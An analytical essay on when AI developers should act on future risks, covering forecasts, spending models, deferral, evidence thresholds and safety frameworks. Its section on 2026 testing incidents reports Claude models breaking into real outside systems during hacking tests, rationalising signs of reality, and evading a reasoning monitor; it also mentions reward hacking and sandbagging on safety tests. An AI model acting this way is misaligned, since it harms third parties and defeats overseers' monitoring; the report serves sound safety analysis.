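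A probability of 35% means odds of about 0.54 to 1, and 65% means about 1.86 to 1. These are minimum figures for Cotton-Barratt's ratio, since his earlier period runs until 2035 and his definition of AI is less demanding. Combined with his other medians, these odds give 8 to 28 in the direct model and 1.6 to 5.6 in the growth model. A sceptic who gave AI only a 20% chance of arriving in the earlier period would get 3.75 and 0.75, so the two models would disagree, as they did in 2015.

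The forecasts can change quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) found in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed. A sharp change in November came mainly from one report, in which the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

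Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI itself accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. This is a good reason to take early arrival more seriously, and to doubt that their models can date it precisely. A developer can choose work that would be worthwhile at both ends of the forecast range, and should not reorganise its whole safety programme every quarter to match one group's median.

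Cotton-Barratt's dividing line is also too late to help with present decisions, because 2027 and 2034 both count as "soon". If a developer moves the line to the end of 2027, the odds of 0.54 to 1.86 apply directly, but the ratio of total work shrinks. For example, if researchers have already spent 300 researcher-years on a problem and add 100 each year, the total would be 400 with AI arriving in one year and 1,300 with AI arriving in ten, a ratio of 3.25 instead of 10. With the relevance ratio still at 1.5, the direct model gives about 2.6 to 9.

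AI could do much of the later research itself. If it multiplied the total amount of later research by ten, work that prepares for an early arrival would become ten times more valuable relative to work that prepares for a late one. But preparation for an arrival in 2027 has to be ready by then, so a three-year research programme would mostly help with a later arrival, however urgent its subject.

### How fast to spend

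A funder faces a similar choice between spending money this year and saving it. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single philanthropist who controls all the money set aside for AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well. Each year the philanthropist can fund AI safety research, buy influence over the people who build AI, or save.

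The main assumptions are as follows:

- Savings grow by 20% a year at first, partly because new donors join, and the rate falls to 8.5%.
- Returns diminish. Doubling a year's spending on research produces 23% more new research, and doubling it on influence produces 15% more new influence.
- Past work loses value. Research loses about 3% a year, while influence halves in about 2.8 years because other companies may overtake the ones the funder has influence over.
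- The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. The first preparations achieve little, later ones achieve much more, and eventually there is little left to gain.
- The funder discounts later success by 2% a year, since another catastrophe could make the work useless.

A computer then searches for the spending plan with the highest chance of success, averaged over the possible arrival dates. The table gives the approximate share of the money to spend each year until 2030. Two entries are ranges because Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures in different places.

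| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year. The model's optimal rate is higher in every case, and it rises further if AGI arrives early, because savings have less time to grow. A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is close, but for saving if it is decades away. In the second case, a small budget spent early would stay on the flat part of the S-curve, so the funder waits until it can afford to reach the steep part.

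The rate of spending matters much more in some cases than in others. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best plan raises the chance of success by a relative 39% when the problem is of medium difficulty and the median arrival date is 2030, but by less than 2% when the problem is hard and the median is 2050. A funder who expects a late, hard problem can therefore worry less about when to spend.

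Six months' warning that AGI was coming raised the model's measure of success by 36% if the funder could spend 10% of its money in that time. A year's warning raised it by 56% if the funder could spend 20%. The possibility of a warning also increased the recommended spending beforehand. A developer that hopes to respond to a warning needs some way of recognising it and a plan for the months that follow.

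The percentages deserve little trust. The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". It accounts poorly for research by outsiders and assumes that spending cannot delay AGI. Its smooth growth rates also leave out the risk that saved money disappears. More than half of the $32.3 billion that Cook counted as the wider community's wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt the next month.

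The results apply to an AI company only in a general way. A company cannot save unused engineer-months and earn 20% interest on them. The nearest equivalent is to spend them on tools and training, which Ord's argument also favours. A company may expect a larger budget next year because its revenue is growing, but that is no reason to leave this year's staff idle. The effect of timing carries over best. When a risk may arrive in a few years, investments have little time to produce benefits, so more of the effort should go directly into mitigation.

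### Leaving work to later AI

A developer might also save effort by leaving a problem to more capable AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider the argument that alignment is the only problem worth preparing for. On this argument, a misaligned superintelligence would take over and nothing else would matter, while an aligned one could solve the remaining problems better than people can today.

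They accept part of this argument. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, searching for drug candidates manually now helps only until that AI arrives, and the results will hardly matter afterwards. They would also postpone most work on nanotechnology and on technology for changing human preferences, although they want a few people to develop expertise in these areas.

But some problems will arrive before AI can solve them. AI may damage public debate before it can help manage the damage. A group of people could also use moderately advanced AI to seize a country or an AI company, and would then control the more advanced AI that others might have used to restore the balance of power.

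In other cases, the chance to deal with a problem comes well before the problem does. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and these may affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years. Some preparations, such as negotiating a treaty or teaching officials enough to follow events, take years regardless of what AI can do. Political terms last for years, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may take office well before then.

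The most unusual opportunity exists only while nobody knows who will win the AI race. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything, so they could agree in advance that the winner will share. Once one side has won, it has no reason to make the deal. The opportunity may end sooner, because a country that thinks it has a 60% chance of winning will probably want more than a guaranteed 20%. The agreement would also need some way to bind a winner much stronger than everyone else.

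Rapid technological change makes all these delays more serious. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. At ten times the historical speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Human decisions and institutions would not speed up as much as the technology, so much more would change during the three years that a treaty might take.

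MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument supports leaving some work to later AI, as long as the developer prepares for the handover. The developer can collect data that a future system will need, write down precise questions, or make a secure version of the AI that officials are allowed to use. MacAskill and Moorhouse think gaining even a few months could matter greatly during rapid change. The developer also has to keep people who can check the later AI's results. It cannot leave all of alignment to later AI, because it would first need to know whether it could trust that AI's research.

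### Formal verification before and after capable AI

In software security, waiting greatly reduced the work needed for one mitigation, formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property and having a computer check the proof. In 2009, researchers published such a proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system. The program had 8,700 lines of code, and the proof had 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years.

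Anthropic's AI model, Claude, has proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use), according to the company's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs, and the project took a few weeks. Fifteen people signed Anthropic's post. Even if all of them had worked on it full-time for two months, the total would be only 2.5 person-years, not counting the AI's computing costs.

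The seL4 team proved that its program always does what its specification says. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a narrower guarantee for the libraries. Developers already had 239 test programs that fed the libraries many inputs to look for crashes. Claude proved that, in a simplified model of the computer, these programs would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed check on any input under 64 megabytes. The libraries could still have other bugs. The effort needed for verification has clearly fallen, but dividing 20 person-years by 123 libraries would be a misleading measure of how far.

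Kleppmann (2025) predicted this change ten months earlier in *Prediction*, arguing that AI would make formal verification much cheaper. Language models often make mistakes, but these do little harm in formal verification because the checking program rejects invalid proofs and the model tries again. A company that read this in December 2025 would have had good reason to put off hiring a large team to write proofs by hand.

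The savings still depended on people who had not waited. Claude's proofs relied on Rocq, an existing proof checker, and the properties came from tests that others had written. Of the 20 person-years spent on seL4, about nine went into general methods and tools, and the team expected that verifying another, similar system would take only six person-years. Every company could have waited until verification took less work, but if all the researchers had waited too, the tools might not have existed.

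Waiting also had a downside. Anthropic notes that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in ordinary software. The same progress that made proofs easy to produce therefore made unproven software more dangerous, and attackers could exploit it before defenders finished their proofs.

AI has not removed the whole problem either. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, explain that a checked proof applies only to the specification and the model of the program behind it. As proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove. Such proofs may help an AI developer secure the computers that store a model's weights, but they help much less against deception, because nobody has a mathematical definition of an honest answer that a proof checker could use.

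### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem with all attempts to regulate new technology. Early on, people can easily change a technology but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Waiting helps people understand a risk, but it may leave them less able to act on what they learn.

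Standards for AI agents are a good example. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that early technical and legal choices still shape the internet, and that people have given little thought to how to trace an agent's actions to the person who sent it. Suppose a developer could add a tracing system to its agents this year for $1 million, or later for $50 million, once thousands of businesses rely on the agents. If there is a 10% chance that society will later need the system, the expected cost of waiting is $5 million.

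The first design may turn out to be wrong, which weakens the case for building it now. If the design has a 30% chance of meeting the later need, acting now costs $1 million plus 70% of $5 million, or $4.5 million, only slightly less than the $5 million cost of waiting. Below a 20% chance, the developer would do better to wait. The calculation includes both sides of the dilemma, with the $50 million reflecting the loss of control and the 20% threshold reflecting the lack of knowledge.

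A developer can often make a good outcome more likely by preparing for change instead of choosing a final design. It might reserve a field for tracing information in the messages between agents, which adds little overhead, and decide later what goes in it. It could also release a product to a few customers first, while withdrawing or changing it is still easy. This approach does not work for irreversible choices, such as publishing a model's weights.

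### Three tests before deferring a risk

Before a developer puts off work on a future risk, it should ask whether the means of reducing the risk will improve, whether it will still have a chance to act, and how long the preparation takes. A rough calculation can combine the answers:

value of working later / value of working now = m × q × (1 − s)

Here m is how many times more a month of work will achieve later, and q is the probability that the chance to act will remain. The share of preventable harm that would happen because of the delay is s, assuming that the chance to act does remain. Waiting is better if the result is above 1. These figures for a two-year delay are invented:

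| Work | m | q | 1 − s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving that old software cannot crash | 20 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 10.8 |
| Research on detecting deception | 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Agreeing with rivals to delay dangerous releases | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The first piece of work can wait even if the estimate of m is several times too high. The agreement needs work now, because better tools would help negotiators only a little and the rivals may soon have less reason to agree. A slightly lower q would reverse the answer for deception research, so the developer should not rely on the calculation to close that project.

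The longer a measure takes to prepare, the more a late start proportionally reduces its chance of being ready in time. Suppose a danger is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next six years. An agreement that takes three years to negotiate has a 50% chance of being ready before the danger arrives if work starts now, and a 33% chance if work starts next year, a reduction of a third. For a safeguard that takes one year to build, the same delay lowers the chance from 83% to 67%, a reduction of a fifth.

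The tests work better for separate tasks than for a whole risk. A developer worried about attacks on its computers could leave most of the proof writing to next year's AI, but start deciding now which properties matter, since that work has not become much easier. It should also assign someone to repeat the calculation on a set date, because work postponed for two years can easily end up never being started.

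## How much evidence to wait for before acting

A developer that puts off work on a risk also has to decide what would make it start. It could wait until the harm appears, until a test shows that a model could cause it, or only until someone explains plausibly how it might happen. Waiting for stronger evidence wastes less effort on false alarms but leaves less time to deal with real dangers.

### OpenAI's argument from continuity

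OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single leap. It now regards AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and it bases an argument for releasing its models on this view:

1. AI progresses in steps, not in one leap.
2. Each system therefore resembles the last one closely enough that lessons from the old system help make the new one safe.
3. Developers learn some of these lessons only when people use a system in the real world.
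4. So releasing systems one after another makes the later ones safer.

OpenAI writes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". This holds only if any harm from the current system is small enough to repair and the developer has time to apply what it learns from each release before the next one. OpenAI partly recognises the first condition, since it might give a future model with unacceptable risks only to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself.

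OpenAI's example of the older view is GPT-2, a language model from February 2019 that could write a few coherent paragraphs. The company withheld the full model because it feared malicious uses, then released a partial version, and the full one months later. OpenAI now says it was acting as people do when they expect a leap, by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power".

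Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who took part in those decisions, disputes this account. Nolan reports that Brundage said publicly that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one, as the company now recommends. None of this depended on expecting a leap. Brundage's larger worry is that a company that sees its past caution as a mistake may demand "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before it acts on a concern, and otherwise keep releasing models.

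GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI was wrong to delay its full release in 2019, since a sensible precaution against an unlikely harm usually proves unnecessary. To judge the decision, we would need to know what OpenAI could have known at the time and what harm the delay did.

OpenAI adds caveats that bring it closer to its critics. It calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It says the best time to act is when harmful effects are beginning to surface, before a risk fully materialises. It also says it looks for ways to study dangerous behaviour in secure settings before anyone has seen that behaviour in use. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how early to act and how much a harmless release proves.

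The second premise also depends on how much consecutive systems differ. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that step-by-step release works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. Some of OpenAI's systems could differ a lot from anything it has released before, which would make lessons from earlier systems less useful.

### When growth outpaces the response

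In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz agrees that releasing models step by step is sensible for now, with proper precautions, but objects to waiting for visible effects before acting. Mowshowitz argues that AI is growing exponentially, so a developer that relies on the impacts it can already observe, for fear of responding too early, will inevitably respond too late.

For example, suppose that the damage from some kind of misuse doubles every six months and a safeguard takes 18 months to build. The damage doubles three times while the developer builds the safeguard, so it ends up eight times as large. If the developer is willing to tolerate at most $80 million of damage a year, it has to start when the damage is only $10 million. In general:

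damage at which to start = highest tolerable damage / 2^(preparation time / doubling time)

If the damage doubles every three months instead, the developer has to start when the damage reaches $1.25 million, and at that level the new misuse may be hard to tell apart from ordinary fraud. If it prepared enough in advance that only six months of work remained, it could wait until the damage reached $20 million. Growth may also level off by itself, in which case a developer that extrapolated the trend would have built a safeguard it didn't need.

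Mowshowitz also expects safety methods to stop working suddenly, even if AI's abilities grow steadily. For instance, a company may rely on engineers to check the code a model writes. This works while the engineers understand the code, but once they don't, it may stop working within one or two new models. Mowshowitz thinks safety methods will probably fail at about the same time as failures become more dangerous, because greater AI ability causes both.

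Layered defences may also fail together, because a model that can get past its safety training can probably get past tests and monitors too. When the stakes are high, Mowshowitz would count four extra layers as at most one more chance to catch the problem.

Releasing a model can also speed up the field. ChatGPT set off a huge increase in the use of AI and in spending on it, which presumably led to later systems being built sooner. A release can therefore teach a developer something but leave it less time to use what it learned. Mowshowitz concludes that step-by-step release is a good policy only if the developer uses it partly to work out when to stop.

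### How smooth AI progress has been

The best reply to Mowshowitz is Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). It defends a more careful version of OpenAI's first premise, called approximate continuity, which holds that general AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. Sudden improvements are manageable as long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general. A model that suddenly gets much better at one skill will usually still lack others it would need for a complicated attack.

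They base this partly on the history of technology. When thousands of people work on improving something, they divide the work into many smaller problems, and a breakthrough on one of them rarely transforms the whole. Scores on broad tests of AI models have also been fairly predictable. In one study, forecasts were off by at most 20 percentage points when researchers extrapolated to ten times as much computing power. In another, researchers predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's computing power.

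Scores on single tasks are less predictable, but most of the sudden jumps researchers have reported were no larger than 50 percentage points. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step, and the two they describe each followed a roughly tenfold increase in computing power.

This is good evidence against a leap from today's chatbots to an AI that can do everything. It is weaker evidence that dangers will appear gradually, because an error of 20 percentage points could separate a useless tool from a dangerous one. Steady progress on small steps can also suddenly change what a model can complete. If an attack takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, raising a model's success rate on each step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of completing the attack from 0.003% to 37%.

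Shah and colleagues discuss the problem of sudden jumps in what AI models can do. Some researchers have argued that these jumps mostly disappear under a different measure, such as partial credit for nearly correct answers. But people usually care whether the whole task succeeds, and researchers may choose the smoother measure only after they have seen the jump. Someone outside the company that developed a model could also discover a better way of using it after its public release, suddenly giving every user abilities that nobody had tested.

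Approximate continuity does not mean that progress will be smooth over time, either. If AI takes over much of AI research, the research effort could grow so fast that several steps happen within a month. In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Filan asked Albanie, who co-wrote the paper, how people would keep up. Albanie answered that the company would have to repeat its checks more and more often and leave much of the safety work to AI. If the company could not be confident enough in those arrangements, it would have to stop development.

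The reply works better against sudden leaps in ability than against sudden failures of safety methods. A developer can use a smooth trend to estimate when a model will be able to do something dangerous and have a test ready by then, but the trend does not show whether the safeguards will still work. If progress becomes very fast, DeepMind's plan, like Mowshowitz's condition, depends on a developer that is willing to stop.

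### The evidence dilemma

For most risks, Shah and colleagues favour a strategy of "observe and mitigate". A developer releases a technology in stages, looks for harm through monitoring and incident reports, and then adds stricter measures for the problems it finds. They warn that premature rules can reduce a technology's benefits without making it safer. Their example is the airline industry, where deregulation had large economic benefits and did not reduce safety.

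Waiting to observe a harm before acting does not work for harms that could seriously damage humanity, because even one occurrence would be unacceptable. During the Manhattan Project, scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by calculation. But a measure that a developer takes before there is much evidence may turn out to be impossible, excessive or unnecessary. Shah and colleagues call this tension the evidence dilemma.

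A simple calculation shows both sides of it. If the choice is between acting now and never acting, a measure is worth its cost when the probability of the harm is above:

cost of the measure / (share of the harm it would prevent × size of the harm)

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would halve the damage from a possible disaster. If the disaster would cause $10 million in damage, the safeguard is worth building only if the disaster is more than 20% likely. If it would cause $10 billion in damage, a probability of 0.02% is enough. Nobody could distinguish a 0.02% risk from no risk by observing today's systems, so a developer that waited for clear evidence would do nothing until the disaster happened.

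However, nobody knows how well an early safeguard will work. If there is a 1-in-100 chance that today's design will suit the eventual danger, the expected share of harm prevented falls from 50% to 0.5%, and the probability of the danger needed to justify acting rises from 0.02% to 2%. The comparison also changes if the developer could build a better safeguard later, as in the models of when work is worth most.

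How much evidence a developer needs before acting depends on the measure as well as on the risk. Keeping complete records of what its AI agents do is cheap, so a vague suspicion of a risk may be enough to justify it. Delaying a product for a year because of the same risk would require much better evidence.

DeepMind's compromise is to prepare for risks from capabilities its researchers can foresee, and to defer more speculative risks until there is more evidence. Foreseeable capabilities could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, with roughly current training methods. They include agents that use software tools, models that can carry out cyberattacks, and AI that does research much as people do. The plan defers preparing for risks from AI that edits its own weights and for any new dangers from superintelligence.

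In 2025, Shah and colleagues deferred addressing goal drift, in which a model learns so much while reasoning about a problem that its goals change. They judged that models were still much too poor at this kind of learning for it to be dangerous. They want developers to keep measuring the ability so that they notice when the risk becomes plausible. Deferring a risk this way is safer than forgetting about it, because developers have a specific sign to look for.

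The rule relies on continuity, since a deferred risk has to become foreseeable before it arrives. The risk also has to become foreseeable early enough for the developer to prepare, because a correct forecast can still come too late.

DeepMind's paper also leaves structural risks out of its plan. These risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, and the paper excludes them partly because a developer can do much less about them. Better evidence would not bring them into a technical plan.

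### Present harms and talk of extinction

Some critics think speculative risks already get too much attention. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later, a *Washington Post* article called existential risk from AI purely hypothetical.

There are good reasons to put present, documented harms first. Investigators can find and count the victims of scams and biased software, so estimating these harms takes less guesswork, and they are less likely to be ranked first by mistake. A developer can also check whether a fix worked. People a product is already harming have a claim on the company that profits from it, and that claim does not depend on any calculation about later generations.

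*Big bang, low bar* replies that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The $10 billion example above follows the same logic. This is a good answer to people who would ignore extinction risk because it is hypothetical, but it does not show that the risk should get more effort than scams, since that depends on what the effort would achieve. A developer that strictly put present harms first would never get to future ones, because there will always be present harms.

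The critics also claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

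Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones, and headlines about catastrophe did not reduce their concern about present harms. Gilardi said in a University of Zurich statement that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'" and that people need to understand both kinds of risk.

This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest form of the claim, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and worrying about extinction uses it up. But the experiments measured what members of the public thought after reading headlines, not how legislators use their time, which subjects young researchers choose or how companies spend money. Some competition within a safety budget is unavoidable, so a company may neglect one of the risks even if the public worries about both.

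Warnings of extinction may also be a poor way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. Concern rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Knowing this is useful for a campaign, but it does not show which risks are larger. A developer that let public concern set its priorities would probably put too few resources into risks that are hard to imagine.

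Some work reduces present and future harm together. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a position between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who want to keep things as they are. They think AI will keep improving quickly and will transform society, but that the speed of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They consider societal resilience (the ability to withstand and recover from harm) the most neglected defence against AI risks.

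Resilience requires less foresight than most mitigations do. A hospital that can restore its records within an hour is better protected against criminals, a hostile state and a malfunctioning AI agent, and nobody has to predict which will come first. AI developers can contribute directly by using AI to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers exploit them, as Shah and colleagues suggest.

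Organisations that change slowly are also slow to improve their defences. A hospital that takes three years to adopt an AI system may take just as long to replace its vulnerable software, while a criminal can use a new model the day it is released. Resilience helps less against harms that leave nobody able to recover, so it cannot replace keeping AI under human control.

### The testing incidents of 2026

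Four incidents at Anthropic in 2026 provide a test of these positions. In each, the company's Claude models entered outside organisations' real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that everything was a simulation with no internet access, but according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the fourth in September.

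People had foreseen much of this. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues had given strengthening sandboxes (sealed test environments) as an example of what developers should do before models could escape. Anthropic had already reported milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models, and in April 2026 it had concluded that its exposure to attacks was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company then moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features.

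That effort overlooked evaluations, especially those in environments built by other companies. Anthropic's tests before release also missed the problem, because none of them combined signs of a simulation with signs of the real world in a task with no permitted solution. DeepMind's rule would have called for preparing for this risk, and Anthropic was doing so. The preparation failed because nobody checked whether a particular environment was really sealed.

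The delay mainly harmed other people. The first incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not start looking for incidents until July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic then found three incidents among 141,006 test runs in one day. It found the January incident in August, in records that the first search had missed. The same partner had built all four tests, so if Anthropic had discovered the January incident promptly, it could probably have prevented the other three.

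Before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records after the fact. The first three incidents it found came from six runs. A random 10% sample would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 1% sample only a 6% chance. Sampling is a reasonable way to find common faults but easily misses rare and serious ones. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

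The victims' defences did not make up for the delay. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusion, and the models had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. This supports Kapoor and colleagues' emphasis on resilience, because ordinary security would have stopped some of these attacks whether they came from a criminal or a misconfigured test.

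Anthropic learned a good deal from the incidents, but at first it misinterpreted them. In July, it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It then re-ran parts of the tests with changed evidence, and in September it concluded that the models had explained away signs that the systems were real and had been willing to cause harm to complete their task. A company that stopped at the first explanation would have closed the connection without changing the models' behaviour.

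The investigation also showed how a safety method can fail. One of Anthropic's monitors, which read the model's reasoning as well as its actions, would have flagged only about 1% of the actions in the most serious incident. It would have missed the rest because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

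The behaviour changed unevenly from one model to the next. In a simulation based on the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.8 took at least one severely harmful action in 39% of runs and Claude Mythos 5 in 82%. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic warns against relying on the exact figures, because the program running the simulation was meant to provoke bad behaviour. Still, a rise and fall this large is evidence for Mowshowitz's view that safety can change abruptly while capability grows steadily.

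The incidents give OpenAI's argument only partial support. Anthropic calls them "valuable warning shots". It used what it learned to improve its tests and monitoring, and its newer models behave better. But the lessons came from tests, not from public use. The standard safeguards on Anthropic's released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely, so releasing the models as usual might never have revealed the problem. Testing without those safeguards revealed it, but also harmed outsiders because the containment failed.

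An earlier decision about Mythos 5 illustrates Brundage's concern about the burden of proof. Anthropic trained one version of the model with some early training exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible instead of working around the obstacle, and one version without them. There was little evidence that the exercises helped, and weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic chose that version because employees found it much more usable.

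Anthropic is now fairly confident that leaving the exercises out was a mistake. In a later experiment, it scored models from 1 to 10 (worst) on how far they twisted evidence to justify their actions. A version trained with a wider set of such exercises averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. The original tests were too imprecise to detect a moderate effect, so Anthropic could not conclude from them that the exercises were useless. It chose the more usable version anyway, in effect requiring proof that a safety measure worked but not that removing it was safe.

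In February 2026, Anthropic had acted on much less evidence. While training another model, Claude Mythos Preview, it noticed early signs of reward hacking, such as notes to a reviewer whom the task had never mentioned. The company changed the exercises that had taught the model this habit and resumed training from an earlier point. This discarded only three days of training, so the company did not have to wait to see whether the habit would become dangerous.

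## Minimum standards and the developer's own interests

Anthropic could fix the reward hacking in Mythos Preview with a setback of three days of training, so it had little to weigh. When a fix would take a year or mean giving up a whole product, a developer that only weighs risks may leave a serious one unaddressed because its engineers would achieve more elsewhere. Under the main alternative, a minimum standard, the developer must reach a set level of safety or stop, regardless of any cost-benefit analysis.

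### Limits on tolerable risk

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, combines such limits with a test of cost. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) suggests three bands. A risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally intolerable whatever the benefits of the activity. A risk below about one in a million a year is broadly acceptable. A risk between these levels is tolerable only if the organisation has made it "as low as reasonably practicable".

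That phrase has a legal meaning. Since a 1949 case about a death in a coal mine, British courts have expected employers to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This test is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which doesn't justify a precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents.

Suppose there is a 1-in-2,000 chance each year that someone will use a developer's model in an attack that kills 1,000 people. The expected harm is half a death a year, or $5 million if each death is valued at $10 million. Ten engineer-months of work on preventing the attack would cut the chance to 1 in 10,000 and remove $4 million of expected harm, while the same time spent on scams would remove $10 million. A developer that weighs the two will work on scams, but one with a limit of 1 in 10,000 for such an attack must work on preventing it or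 withdraw the model. If it works on prevention, it leaves $6 million more expected harm than if it had worked on scams.

The developer has now reached its limit, and $1 million of expected harm remains. Another safeguard would halve that but cost $800,000. It fails an ordinary cost-benefit analysis because it would prevent only $500,000 of harm. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the safeguard is required under the British test. The law sets no fixed multiple, so a developer and a regulator could easily disagree about this case.

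Tests of this kind also affect how large the safety budget should be. When the developer divided 100 engineer-months among risks A, B and C, the last month spent on each removed $600,000 of harm. If an engineer-month costs $100,000, then even under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the developer should keep hiring until the last month removes only $100,000 of harm. That would take 600 engineer-months instead of 100.

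The best argument for a limit is that the people who would die in the attack may gain nothing from the scam filter. They can reasonably object to a large risk even if the developer is saving other people more money. A limit also doesn't depend on estimates of influence, which are often guesses.

Such a limit depends on an estimate of the risk, though, and nobody can measure a 1-in-10,000 chance of an attack that has never happened. Estimates from the Delphi panel and the forecasting tournaments differed by a factor of 60 or more, so a developer could pass or fail the same limit depending on which estimate it used. AI companies have mostly avoided this problem by basing their standards on what a model can do, which they can at least test.

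### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI adopted the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a way for the capability to cause severe harm.
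- **Measurable:** Tests can follow the capability closely.
- **Severe:** The harm could reach the level above.
- **Net new:** Nobody could cause the same harm with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly repair it.

Three areas qualify, each with two capability levels:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without human help |
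| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

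A model at the High level generally needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model.

The five criteria sort many risks before any weighing begins. Ordinary scams are too small to qualify, and a gradual loss of jobs would probably fail the last criterion. Risks that nobody can measure well go on a separate list for research. That list includes the risk that models deliberately do badly on safety tests, which could invalidate the tests that the rest of the framework relies on.

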